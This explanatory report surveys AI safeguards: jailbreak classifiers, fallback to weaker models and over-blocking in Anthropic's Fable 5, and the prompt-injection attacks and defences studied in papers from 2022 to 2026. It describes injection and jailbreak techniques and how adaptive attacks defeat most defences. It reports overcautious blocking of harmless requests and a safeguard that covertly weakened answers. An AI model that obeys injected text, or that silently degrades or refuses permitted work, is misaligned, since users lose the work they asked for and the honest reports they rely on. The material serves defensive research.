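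These attacks also made the assistant less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with another. Cunningham and colleagues were still concerned, because the gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the assistant's capability less.

The remedy was an exchange classifier, which assesses the answer alongside the prompt while the assistant is writing. This didn't require a new model, because the existing input classifier worked well when given both the prompt and the answer. Attack research had exposed the weakness, and changing what the classifier receives addressed it without a list of disguises to train on.

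The exchange classifier needed 50% more computing power than the old pair. Cunningham and colleagues therefore had a classifier that used about a third as much computing power check every exchange first, and sent only what it flagged, about 10% of traffic, to the better one. If the first classifier uses 1 unit per exchange and the better one uses 3, then 100 exchanges use 100 + 30 = 130 units, compared with 300 for using the better one on everything.

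In this arrangement, the service blocks an exchange only if both classifiers flag it, so an attack gets through if either one misses it. If each missed 10% of attacks independently, 19% would get through. The first classifier must therefore miss very few attacks, but it can raise many false alarms, since each one only leads to a second check.

The first stage still accounted for 77% of the cost. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the assistant has already computed:

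p_t = σ(W · ψ_t + b)

Here ψ_t is the list of the assistant's internal numbers at token t, W and b are learned, and σ turns the result into a probability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, for one of Google's open models, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. Ball and colleagues' theorem about fast prompt filters doesn't cover the probe, because the theorem assumes that the filter can't inspect the model's internals.

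Training a probe is awkward because the labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two exchanges start with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to something harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate throughout the shared paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues average the raw scores over 16 tokens to get z_t, then weight the error at each token by

w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ exp(z_s / τ), summed over every token s

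When the constant τ is 1, averaged scores of −3, −3 and 3 receive weights of about 0.2%, 0.2% and 99.5%. The probe can therefore rate the harmless opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In an exchange that stays harmless, a confident false alarm gets nearly all the weight, so training strongly discourages it.

The final system runs the probe on everything and sends about 5.5% of traffic to an exchange classifier. It then combines the two raw scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. On recorded attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, so combining the probe with a small classifier worked much better than using either alone. However, the researchers chose the weights for that comparison on the test data. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests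 than the separate classifiers did.

The table compares the designs. A "serious weakness" means an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the older design | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
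| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic says the final system needs roughly 1% of the computing power it takes to run Claude Opus 4, down from 23.7% for the 2025 system. It also reports that refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% with the system in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. Compared with the updated version of the older design in the table, refusals fell by about a third, and the exchange classifier alone refused fewer requests than the final system.

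The evidence for greater robustness is thinner, because the last row's 5.1 comes from one weakness in 198,000 attempts and the first row's 18.7 comes from 13 in 695,000. If both designs were equally weak and discoveries came at random, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur about 15% of the time. The exercises also used different questions and payments. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours, but experts outside the bounty programme found some for the design in the third row, with substantial effort and automated tools.

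OpenAI also uses two stages. Cunningham and colleagues describe its 2025 system as starting with a fast classifier that checks whether a conversation concerns biology, and running a more compute-intensive one only if it does. Anthropic's first stage instead checks directly for jailbreak attempts. Identifying a topic is easier, but a topic filter also sends harmless biology conversations, such as homework help, to the second stage, and an attacker may be able to disguise the topic.

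### Falling back to a weaker model

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that covered far more than weapons. They flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one (distillation). Anthropic considered the model capable enough at hacking and biology to cause serious damage without them. If one fired, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice about the switch. A small group of vetted organisations got the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, under the name Claude Mythos 5.

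An external bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks completely, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can detect them before people use them widely. It keeps all traffic to these models for 30 days to help with this. It suspended access to Fable 5 later in June and then restored it.

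Anthropic had deliberately set the classifiers to block some harmless requests, and estimated that they would fire in under 5% of sessions. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% in the earlier study, which is a share of requests. If a session has 20 requests and the classifiers fire at random, 5% of sessions corresponds to about 0.26% of requests, about five times the earlier rate.

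Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains the reasoning with a diagram of requests, ordered from clearly harmless to clearly harmful. Dual-use requests, which could serve either medicine or a weapons programme, are near the middle. Anthropic blocked those and a "safety margin" of requests that were very likely harmless. At launch, this margin covered almost all of biology.

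A simple calculation shows when such a margin makes sense. Let p be the chance that a request is harmful, M the cost of answering a harmful one, and B the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is better on average if

p > B / (B + M)

If M is 1,000 times B, the service should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. Nearly all the requests it blocks near that threshold will therefore be innocent. Dalvi and colleagues set the opposite priorities for their spam filter, treating the loss of a legitimate email as ten times as bad as letting spam through.

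Fallback reduces B because the user gets a somewhat weaker answer instead of none. If that makes a wrong block a fifth as harmful, the threshold for blocking drops to about 0.02%, which justifies a wider margin. Fallback can therefore lead a company to block more, though the formula still depends on M, which nobody can measure.

### Blocked at "hello"

The margin affected users within a day of launch. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the classifiers that day, but soon stopped doing so.

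*It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes a bug report about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from Mike Famulare, who models diseases at a research institute within the Gates Foundation. The tool switched to the weaker model at the start of essentially every session on Famulare's account, including one where the only message was "hello!" with no files open. Other programmers filed similar reports about harmless messages. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

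The false positives are unevenly spread, as they are in content moderation, where they fall more heavily on dialect speakers. Most people rarely ask about viruses or software vulnerabilities, but someone who works on them may find the stronger model almost unusable.

Fallback also complicated independent testing of the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log, not in the answer. Evaluators had to search the logs to tell which answers came from Opus 4.8.

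The angriest complaints were about a safeguard that users couldn't see. If someone asked for help building advanced language models, Fable 5 would give a deliberately weakened answer without telling them. Anthropic had disclosed this in the model's long safety document and estimated that it would affect 0.03% of traffic. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, objected in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Lambert accepted that Anthropic had the right to use visible filters, even frustrating ones, but could not trust a model that became less capable without notice.

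Anthropic apologised within two days and made these blocks visible too. It explained to developers, in a statement Willison reproduces, that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause fewer false positives. Secrecy does have this advantage, but this is the kind of reliance on secrecy that Kerckhoffs advised against. Hiding the blocks also left honest users unable to tell a weakened answer from the model's best attempt.

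### Narrowing the biology filter

On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced a new biology classifier that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Staff rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts to comment, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. They did this instead of simply raising the threshold for blocking, which would have let through more harmful requests along with the harmless ones.

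Most of the benefit went to people with everyday questions about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork, and to doctors and nurses. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research requests, but published no miss rate alongside the 85%. Without one, it is hard to judge how much protection, if any, the company gave up.

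A better classifier may not be able to solve the remaining problem. Anthropic points out that making some vaccines requires growing the germ they protect against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. A legitimate scientist and an attacker could send identical requests, which no filter that judges only the text could tell apart. Anthropic therefore checks the person, through programmes that give vetted researchers looser safeguards.

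Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* also sets out the rules for the newer Fable 5.1 and 5.2. Hacking requests fall back to Opus 4.8, and requests about biology or building advanced language models fall back to Opus 5. Attempts to extract the model's private reasoning get no answer from any model. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memories, so text the user never typed can cause a block.

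Anthropic now charges for some requests that it blocks before the model writes anything, including those in biology, to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. An attacker who needs thousands of tries must pay for each failure. A biologist whose harmless question the classifier wrongly blocks must also pay, although Anthropic limits the charge to the categories where it says false positives are rarest.

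## Assistants that read untrusted text and act on it, 2022 to 2026

A safeguard classifier looks for forbidden content, but a prompt injection needn't contain any. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request to transfer fifty dollars to a numbered account. The request is an ordinary instruction if the user typed it, but an attack if it came from a document the user asked the assistant to summarise. Because the wording is identical, a filter that checks only the wording can't distinguish the two cases.

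The software developer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022. In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) describe an employer who uses a model to score job applications out of ten, and an applicant who hides a line in tiny print telling the model to answer "10". The number 10 is harmless, so training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't help. Unlike in a jailbreak, the victim is the person using the tool. If the model is an agent, it carries out the attacker's instructions with the user's accounts and permissions.

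### Why the fix for SQL injection doesn't carry over

An agent's instructions and the text it reads reach the model in one stream, with only tags to mark where each part begins. Telephone networks once had a similar flaw. They sent control signals over the same line as the caller's voice, so someone could get free calls by blowing a toy whistle with the right pitch. Phone companies fixed this by moving the signals to a separate channel.

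Web developers fixed SQL injection in much the same way. Suppose the school library's website searches for books by title. A vulnerable site pastes the visitor's text into a database command, but a well-written one uses a prepared statement. It sends the database a fixed command with a blank for the title, then sends the visitor's text separately. Because the database has already parsed the command, it can only treat the text as a title to look for.

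David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models can't copy the fix for SQL injection. A database handles commands and values by different mechanisms, whereas a model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can train a model to favour some text over other text, but the model still has no separate mechanism for instructions. David C therefore thinks nobody may ever fully prevent prompt injection, and recommends treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that misuses its special permissions because someone without them has tricked it.

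Another difference is that a library search never needs a book's title to decide which command to run, but people often want an assistant to act on what it reads. In one task from AgentDojo, a widely used test of agents in simulated workplaces, the user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment accordingly. An agent that never let the notice affect its actions couldn't do this.

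### Judging the speaker by style

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) investigated how models identify who is speaking. They took passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in the tags for five roles in turn: the developer, the user, a tool, the model's reasoning and the model's answer. They trained a linear probe to identify the role from the model's internal activations. The passages were the same for every role, so the probe could learn only how the tags changed those activations.

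The researchers applied the probe to a conversation about gardening. On average, it gave the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning. The average was 83% after they removed every tag and 85% when they tagged the whole conversation as the user's words. The model represented text that sounded like reasoning in the same way as text tagged as reasoning, and the style outweighed a tag that contradicted it. In four open models, text that sounded like a user's request but was tagged as a tool's output still had an average probability of 76% to 88% of being the user's.

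This confusion predicted whether attacks worked. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send a file to a stranger, the researchers kept the planted command the same and varied the text around it. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the model's internal numbers least resembled those for a user's words, and 70% of the time in the group with the closest resemblance. A separate experiment gave stronger evidence that style is a cause. When the researchers reworded attacks that imitated a model's reasoning, removing the style but keeping the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

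Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist familiar injections mainly by recognising them, not by tracking where text came from. With all but one of the models, standard injections succeeded against their agent at most 2% of the time. Injections with imitated reasoning succeeded 56% to 70% of the time. The probes covered only four open models of moderate size, so the evidence about what happens inside larger commercial models is indirect.

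### Marking the untrusted text

Many defences try to make the source of each piece of text clearer to the model. Hines and colleagues, at Microsoft, tested three ways of marking untrusted text, which they call spotlighting. The developer can put special symbols before and after the text, replace every space in it with an unusual character, or convert all of it into a simple code that the model can read. In each case, the developer explains the marking in the instructions and tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text.

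When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised documents without a defence, attacks succeeded more than half the time. Putting symbols at the beginning and end of each document roughly halved the success rate, replacing the spaces in the text cut it to 3.1%, and encoding the text cut it to zero. Encoding also made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at ordinary language tasks, although the more capable GPT-4 handled encoded text well. Replacing the spaces caused no measurable drop in performance.

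All 1,000 test documents contained variations on one simple attack that told the model to reply with a particular keyword. Hines and colleagues warn that an attacker who learns which symbols mark the beginning and end of the document could insert the same symbols.

Google tried a version that inserts a marker every eight characters. Hines and colleagues wanted the marks to provide a continuous signal of where the text came from, but *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that they work mainly by splitting the attacker's key phrases into unfamiliar tokens, which would mean they hide the attack from the model more than they identify its source. The paper adds that the marks would probably work less well in some languages.

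### Training a model to rank its instructions

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, tried to train models to rank instructions by their source. The developer's instructions rank highest, followed by the user's messages, the model's own outputs and finally the outputs of tools. A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is consistent with the higher-ranked ones, and otherwise ignore it or refuse.

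The training examples cover instructions that fit together and instructions that conflict. For the first kind, a language model split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into separate instructions. The researchers placed these at different ranks and trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. To produce injections for web pages, they trained another model to write instructions that confused the original model, then inserted those instructions into search results.

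Wallace and colleagues say a model should ideally follow a harmless instruction on a web page, such as one to click a link for a match score, but for simplicity they trained their model to ignore all instructions on web pages.

Wallace and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, one trained with these examples and one without. The examples improved robustness by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training. The trained model's ordinary abilities didn't suffer, but it wrongly refused or ignored more requests on two tests of harmless messages that looked like attacks. Wallace and colleagues expected powerful attacks to still get through. OpenAI later used the method in GPT-4o mini.

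Products that combine text from many sources may need more than a few ranks of instructions. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five ranks and treats violations of the higher ones as more serious.

### StruQ and SecAlign

StruQ imitates the prepared statement more closely. The application sends its instruction and the data separately, and a program called the front end puts a reserved separator between them. The front end deletes anything in the data that could pass for the separator, so an attacker can't forge it. The researchers train the model on ordinary examples and on examples with an extra instruction in the data, so that it learns to ignore such instructions.

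The front end is the only part of StruQ that gives the kind of protection a database has. It reliably keeps the separator out of the data, but the model still has to learn what the separator means, and that learning can fail. In tests on Llama, StruQ reduced the success rate of every handwritten attack to below 2%, but an automated search using the model's gradients still succeeded 58% of the time, down from 97%.

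Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) argued in *SecAlign* that StruQ's training goal was incomplete because it makes the right answer more likely but never shows the model the wrong one. In a classifier with two labels, raising the probability of one lowers that of the other. A language model has so many possible answers that making one more likely may have little effect on the probability of the answer the attacker wants.

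SecAlign therefore trains on pairs of answers. Suppose the instruction is to give a recipe for a named dish, and the data contains the word "omelette" followed by a question about the history of yoga. The preferred answer, y⁺, is an omelette recipe. The rejected answer, y⁻, is about yoga. Training minimises

−log σ( β · [ log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) ] )

where x is the input, π and π₀ give an answer's probability after and before this training, σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and β is 0.1. At the start both ratios are 1 and the error is 0.69. Suppose training leaves the recipe's probability alone and makes each token of a 20-token answer about yoga 2.7 times less likely. The error falls to about 0.13, although the model's handling of the real request hasn't changed.

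The table shows the success rate of the strongest attack tested on two small models. The goal of the attacks was to make the model begin its answer with a fixed phrase.

| Model | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 97% | 45% | 8% |

SecAlign trained models only on simple injections, so their resistance to the automated attacks is evidence that the training generalised. The training also left the models' scores on ordinary instructions unchanged, but those scores came from single questions and answers, and the results for agents turned out to be different.

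Some of the same researchers found the problem when they tried SecAlign on larger models. SecAlign had placed all its practice injections at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction in its input, wherever it came from (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025, *Meta-SecAlign*). In an agent, the last instruction is often the user's request, so the model sometimes returned nothing.

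They fixed this by moving about half of the practice injections to the beginning of the data and using the original model's own answers as training examples. The table shows AgentDojo results for Llama 3.3 70B. Both trained versions were trained on the model's own answers.

| Training | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 14.7% |
| Injections only at the end | 15.5% | 0% |
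| Injections at the beginning or end | 84.5% | 1.9% |

The agent in the middle row has the best security score because it does almost nothing, which makes it hard to hijack. In a separate web-browsing test, the repaired version completed 59.5% of tasks, the undefended model 62.2%, and the original SecAlign 45.9%.

All these methods reduce the chance that an injection fools the model, but none provably prevents it. Attackers who later adapted to defences of this kind succeeded much more often than the static tests had suggested.

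### Keeping the planner away from the data

The alternative is to assume that the model will sometimes be fooled and limit the consequences. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant between two models. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, but never receives untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes data between them.

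If a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch the email and store it under a name such as VAR1, then another to summarize VAR1. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model, stores the summary as VAR2, and shows VAR2 to the user. The privileged model receives only the names. An instruction in the email to delete the inbox can reach the quarantined model, but that model cannot delete anything.

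The controller can safely pass some results back to the privileged model. If the quarantined model labels emails "urgent" or "not urgent", the controller can check that the result is one of those two labels. An attacker might cause an email to be mislabeled but couldn't use the label to send new instructions.

Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake could let untrusted text reach the privileged model. The quarantined model's output could also persuade the user to copy private information somewhere unsafe. Asking the user to approve each risky action was the best existing defence, but Willison expected people to start clicking "OK" without reading.

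Two years later, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) pointed out another weakness. The attacker can't change the plan but can change the values that go into it. If the plan is to find Bob's address in some notes and send him a document, an instruction planted in the notes could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. The assistant would then follow the correct plan but send the document to the attacker.

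### A reminder email in CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich built a system called CaMeL to deal with this weakness. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, illustrates it with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. The privileged model sees only this request. It writes a short program with three steps: get the last email, have the quarantined model extract Bob's address from it, and send a reminder to that address.
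2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels it as coming from an untrusted source.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter checks that the result has the form of an email address, and gives it the same label as the email it came from.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a rule that the recipient must be someone the user trusts. If the address belongs to a known contact, it sends the reminder. If not, it asks the user to approve the message.

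If the email contains a planted instruction to return a stranger's address, the quarantined model may follow it, and the result will pass the format check. But the program still has only three steps, and the rule stops the reminder before it goes to the stranger.

The labels also record who may read each piece of data. If Ann and Bob may read one document and Bob and Carol may read another, only Bob may receive a summary of both. CaMeL checks where an email's contents came from, so it is more precise than a sandbox, which only restricts a program to approved operations. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a sandbox that permits email will also permit an ordinary-looking email full of stolen data.

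CaMeL's design required no collection of past injections. An injection's persuasiveness also makes no difference to the interpreter, which doesn't interpret what the text says. CaMeL is therefore evidence against the claim that attacks must come before defences. Thinking about attacks was still useful, since Debenedetti and colleagues found the flaw in Willison's design by working out how someone would exploit it.

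### What CaMeL guarantees, and what it costs

If its interpreter and rules are correct, CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add steps to the program or send data anywhere the rules forbid. *Operationalizing CaMeL* raises a concern about the interpreter, which runs a restricted form of Python. Python is a general-purpose language with features that make it hard to prove where data can flow. The paper recommends a smaller language designed for security, with simple conditions and a limit on how often a loop can repeat.

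Like the certificates for classifiers, the guarantee covers only the events its proof describes. It doesn't cover whether what the assistant tells the user is true. An injection can still make the quarantined model write a misleading summary or return the address of the wrong trusted contact.

Someone also has to write the rules and update them. If the rules are too strict, the assistant will keep asking for approval, and users may stop reading the requests. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about any design that needs ordinary users to think about security policies.

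CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without it. Some losses are inherent in planning before reading. If a user asks an assistant to do whatever the latest email requests, for example, the privileged model has nothing to plan. Other losses may shrink as models get better at planning and programming, as *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) expects. The paper considers the loss in completed tasks modest compared with the gain in security. It also examines systems of several agents, where an injection that one agent reads in a database can spread to another.

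### Choosing what an agent gives up

A 2025 catalogue for developers lists six designs. Conffab's *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* reproduces the catalogue's main argument, that a general-purpose agent is unlikely to be reliably safe with current language models, so developers should build agents that can do less. Two of the designs are Willison's pair of models and the approach CaMeL uses, in which a model writes a program. The table describes the other four.

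| Design | Restriction | What the agent can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Use what one action finds to choose the next |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading any untrusted text | Change the plan when it learns something new |
| Map and reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Compare the documents' full text |
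| Minimal context | Software removes the user's message before the model writes its final answer | Refer back to the user's exact words |

The school library's chatbot could use the first design if it only had to open the right page for a request. It would need a looser design to recommend books based on reviews, which anyone can write.

Simpler rules limit an agent's permissions. David C favours giving a model no more privileges than whoever wrote the text it is reading. An assistant that reads emails from strangers would have only the tools its owner would give a stranger. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send information out. Meta's "Rule of Two" lets an agent have at most two of these three in a session unless a person approves its actions.

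These rules reduce the damage but don't eliminate it. An agent with private data and untrusted text but no way to send anything out could still delete its user's files. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports that the security researcher Ariel Fogel has seen attacks that work when an agent has only two of these three capabilities. Fogel also described attacks in which a list of approved commands helped the attacker because it already included the ones they needed.

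In *Composable Trust for Language Models*, Shkolnikov (2026) separates what software can prove from what it can only measure. Shkolnikov ranks every source of text and gives anything made from several sources the lowest of their ranks. Code outside the model permits an action only if the inputs controlling it rank high enough. Because there are only a few ranks, Shkolnikov could check every combination and prove that untrusted text can't authorise an action.

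The proof covers the system's actions but not the wording of its answers. To protect the wording, the system asks the model to rewrite untrusted text as plain facts before using it. With a Gemma 4 model, combining this rewriting with a form of marking raised the share of attacks that failed to affect the answer from 27% to 94%, and made ordinary answers about 4% worse. Against attackers who adapted to the defence, the share was 87%, and the proof about actions still held.

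### Few incidents, first place

Published success rates only partly show how vulnerable agents are in use. In figures from May 2025 that Willison (2026) reproduces, Claude Opus 4 resisted 71% of injections by itself and 89% with additional safeguards. In Gray Swan's later test of Claude Opus 4.5, described earlier, 4.7% of single tries succeeded. The tests were different, so the drop from 11% to 4.7% doesn't measure progress, and newer models have replaced both. Willison argues that even a defence that works 99% of the time gets a failing grade in application security, because attackers look for the remaining 1%. That standard is about right for an agent that can empty a bank account but too strict for one that can only do harmless things.

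In August 2026, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, published a new list of the ten biggest risks for applications built on language models. Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reports that prompt injection came first for the third year in a row. Prompt injection wouldn't have been in the top ten if OWASP had ranked the risks by recorded incidents alone.

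According to Cyber Security News, the project collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Incident data counted for about 25% of the ranking and practitioners' votes for about 75%, so first place mostly reflects practitioners' judgement.

OWASP attributes the low number of incidents to companies' efforts to stop injections, which leave few clean cases for public databases. This is plausible, but the number would also be low if few criminals had yet tried, or if victims didn't realise that an injection had caused their loss. Google's search of the web found mostly pranks and promotion, which suggests that serious attempts were still uncommon. David C warns against taking comfort from this, because SQL injection became known in the 1990s but attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to use databases that their developers hadn't protected.

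OWASP advises developers to assume that an injection will eventually get past the model's defences, and to restrict what the model may do and where its outputs can go. OWASP also moved "excessive agency", meaning too many tools, permissions or unsupervised decisions, from sixth to third place on its list. David C adds that developers should log failed attempts to use tools, because an attacker will probably need several tries and the early failures may reveal the attack. If the remaining risk is too high, David C advises against using a language model for that job.

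## Defences retested by attackers who know them, 2025 to 2026

Spotlighting, StruQ, Meta-SecAlign and circuit breakers all did well in their designers' tests. In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues retested twelve defences, including these four, with attacks adapted to each one. The team came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, and two members, Carlini and Tramèr, had also worked on the 2020 retest of image defences. The designers of most of the twelve defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

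### How the retest worked

Every attack followed the same loop. The attacker proposes a text, sends it to the defended system, scores the result, keeps the most promising texts and revises them. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop with gradients, with a language model trained to attack through reinforcement learning, and with a search program that revised a pool of earlier attempts. They used gradients on only one defence. They also held a competition with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants.

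For each defence, the researchers chose the attacks they expected to work best, then checked the successes by hand. The check was necessary because an automated attacker can exploit the scoring. One learned to score highly against StruQ in a way that gave no useful evidence about StruQ's robustness.

The table groups the defences by type. Nasr and colleagues mostly kept each designer's own test, so the figures don't rank the defences.

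| Type | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the prompt | Spotlighting | Over 95% |
| | Repeating the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| | RPO, a protective prompt tuned by a program | 96% to 98% |
| Training | Circuit breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | Meta-SecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% each |
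| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
| | MELON | 76% |

The hidden checks depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the untrusted text, and treats a failure as a sign that the text contains instructions. MELON runs an agent twice, once with the user's request and once with a harmless substitute. If the agent takes the same action both times, the action probably came from the untrusted text.

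Static tests had not revealed these weaknesses. On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, Meta-SecAlign's attack success rate was 2%. Nasr and colleagues blame training on fixed or weak attacks, an approach that had also failed for images. Many of the texts that got past the detectors looked harmless, so a detector strict enough to flag them would also have flagged many honest texts. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

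The results also depended on the model behind the defence. Spotlighting lowered the search program's success rate from 100% to 99% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 75% to 47% with GPT-5 Mini. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would raise the success rate on GPT-5 Mini, but they didn't test this.

The study left out CaMeL and similar designs, because an agent that plans before it reads untrusted text would have defeated most of the test attacks automatically. Five of the fourteen authors had also worked on CaMeL. The study therefore provides strong evidence against relying on a model or a detector to recognise attacks, but little evidence about limiting what an agent can do.

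### People, programs and the authors' advice

People and the search program attacked the same 29 test cases. At least one person succeeded in every case, while the program succeeded in 69%, but the comparison is between up to several hundred people and a single run of the program. Only three people tried all 29 cases. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

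Nasr and colleagues count a defence as broken if anyone gets through, but the competition's results also show how often attacks succeeded. In one challenge, 11.1% of submitted texts succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro in reasoning mode, and 0.4% succeeded when MELON protected it. A company that can spot failed attempts and close accounts might still value that 28-fold reduction. But success rates probably also reflect who took part and how much practice they had. In a challenge with PromptGuard, the success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash was higher with the detector (23.8%) than without it (9.3%), and the detector is unlikely to have helped attackers.

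Nasr and colleagues advise designers to try as hard as possible to break their own defences. Tests can't prove that a defence is robust, so an evaluation can at best "fail to prove that the defense is broken". Surviving automated attacks is necessary but not sufficient to show robustness. Nasr and colleagues also say that designers shouldn't build defences to beat the particular attacks in the study. They recommend that companies give human testers full details of the defence, and that academics spend time attacking their own work by hand, then release the code with a simple interface so that others can attack it too.

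### Why success is harder to define than for images

Standard image tests have exact rules for what an attacker may change and what counts as success. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that tests of language models lack such rules. The attacker may write anything, and success means a "harmful" answer, which is a matter of judgement. If a user pastes in a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful but the user has gained nothing, and no agreed rule excludes such cases. People without expertise also struggle to judge whether dangerous instructions would work.

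Researchers often use another language model as the judge, which causes further problems:

- Many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it is useless.
- An attack that fools the defended model may also fool the judge, which then records a successful attack as a failure.
- A defence may include a filter that resembles the judge. Both then miss the same harmful answers, so the defence looks better than it is. A defence that used the judge itself as its filter would get a perfect score by definition.

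Comparisons over time are difficult too, because companies update their models without announcing it, as Jigsaw did with Perspective.

Rando and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers think the new problems are messier because they are real, unlike tiny changes to images. Others think jailbreaks may be conceptually simpler to prevent, since a model must only never produce certain outputs, whereas an image classifier must still use every label when it is correct. Rando and colleagues want each paper to say whether it studies a real security problem or aims at scientific understanding. They say an attack on a vaguely defined target can be worthwhile for studying security, but they recommend narrow problems with exact definitions for scientific understanding.

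### Checking replies in ordinary code

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) studied a narrow problem of this kind, keeping a known secret. They put three secrets in the developer's instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro, turned off its built-in safety filters, and tested nine configurations, one with no defence. An attacking program, also built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, sent ten messages per round and used the replies to improve the next ten. The table shows how long seven of the configurations lasted before a reply revealed all or nearly all of the protected information.

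| Defence | Round of the severe leak |
|---|---|
| Screening the user's messages | 39 |
| Telling the model never to reveal secrets | 49 |
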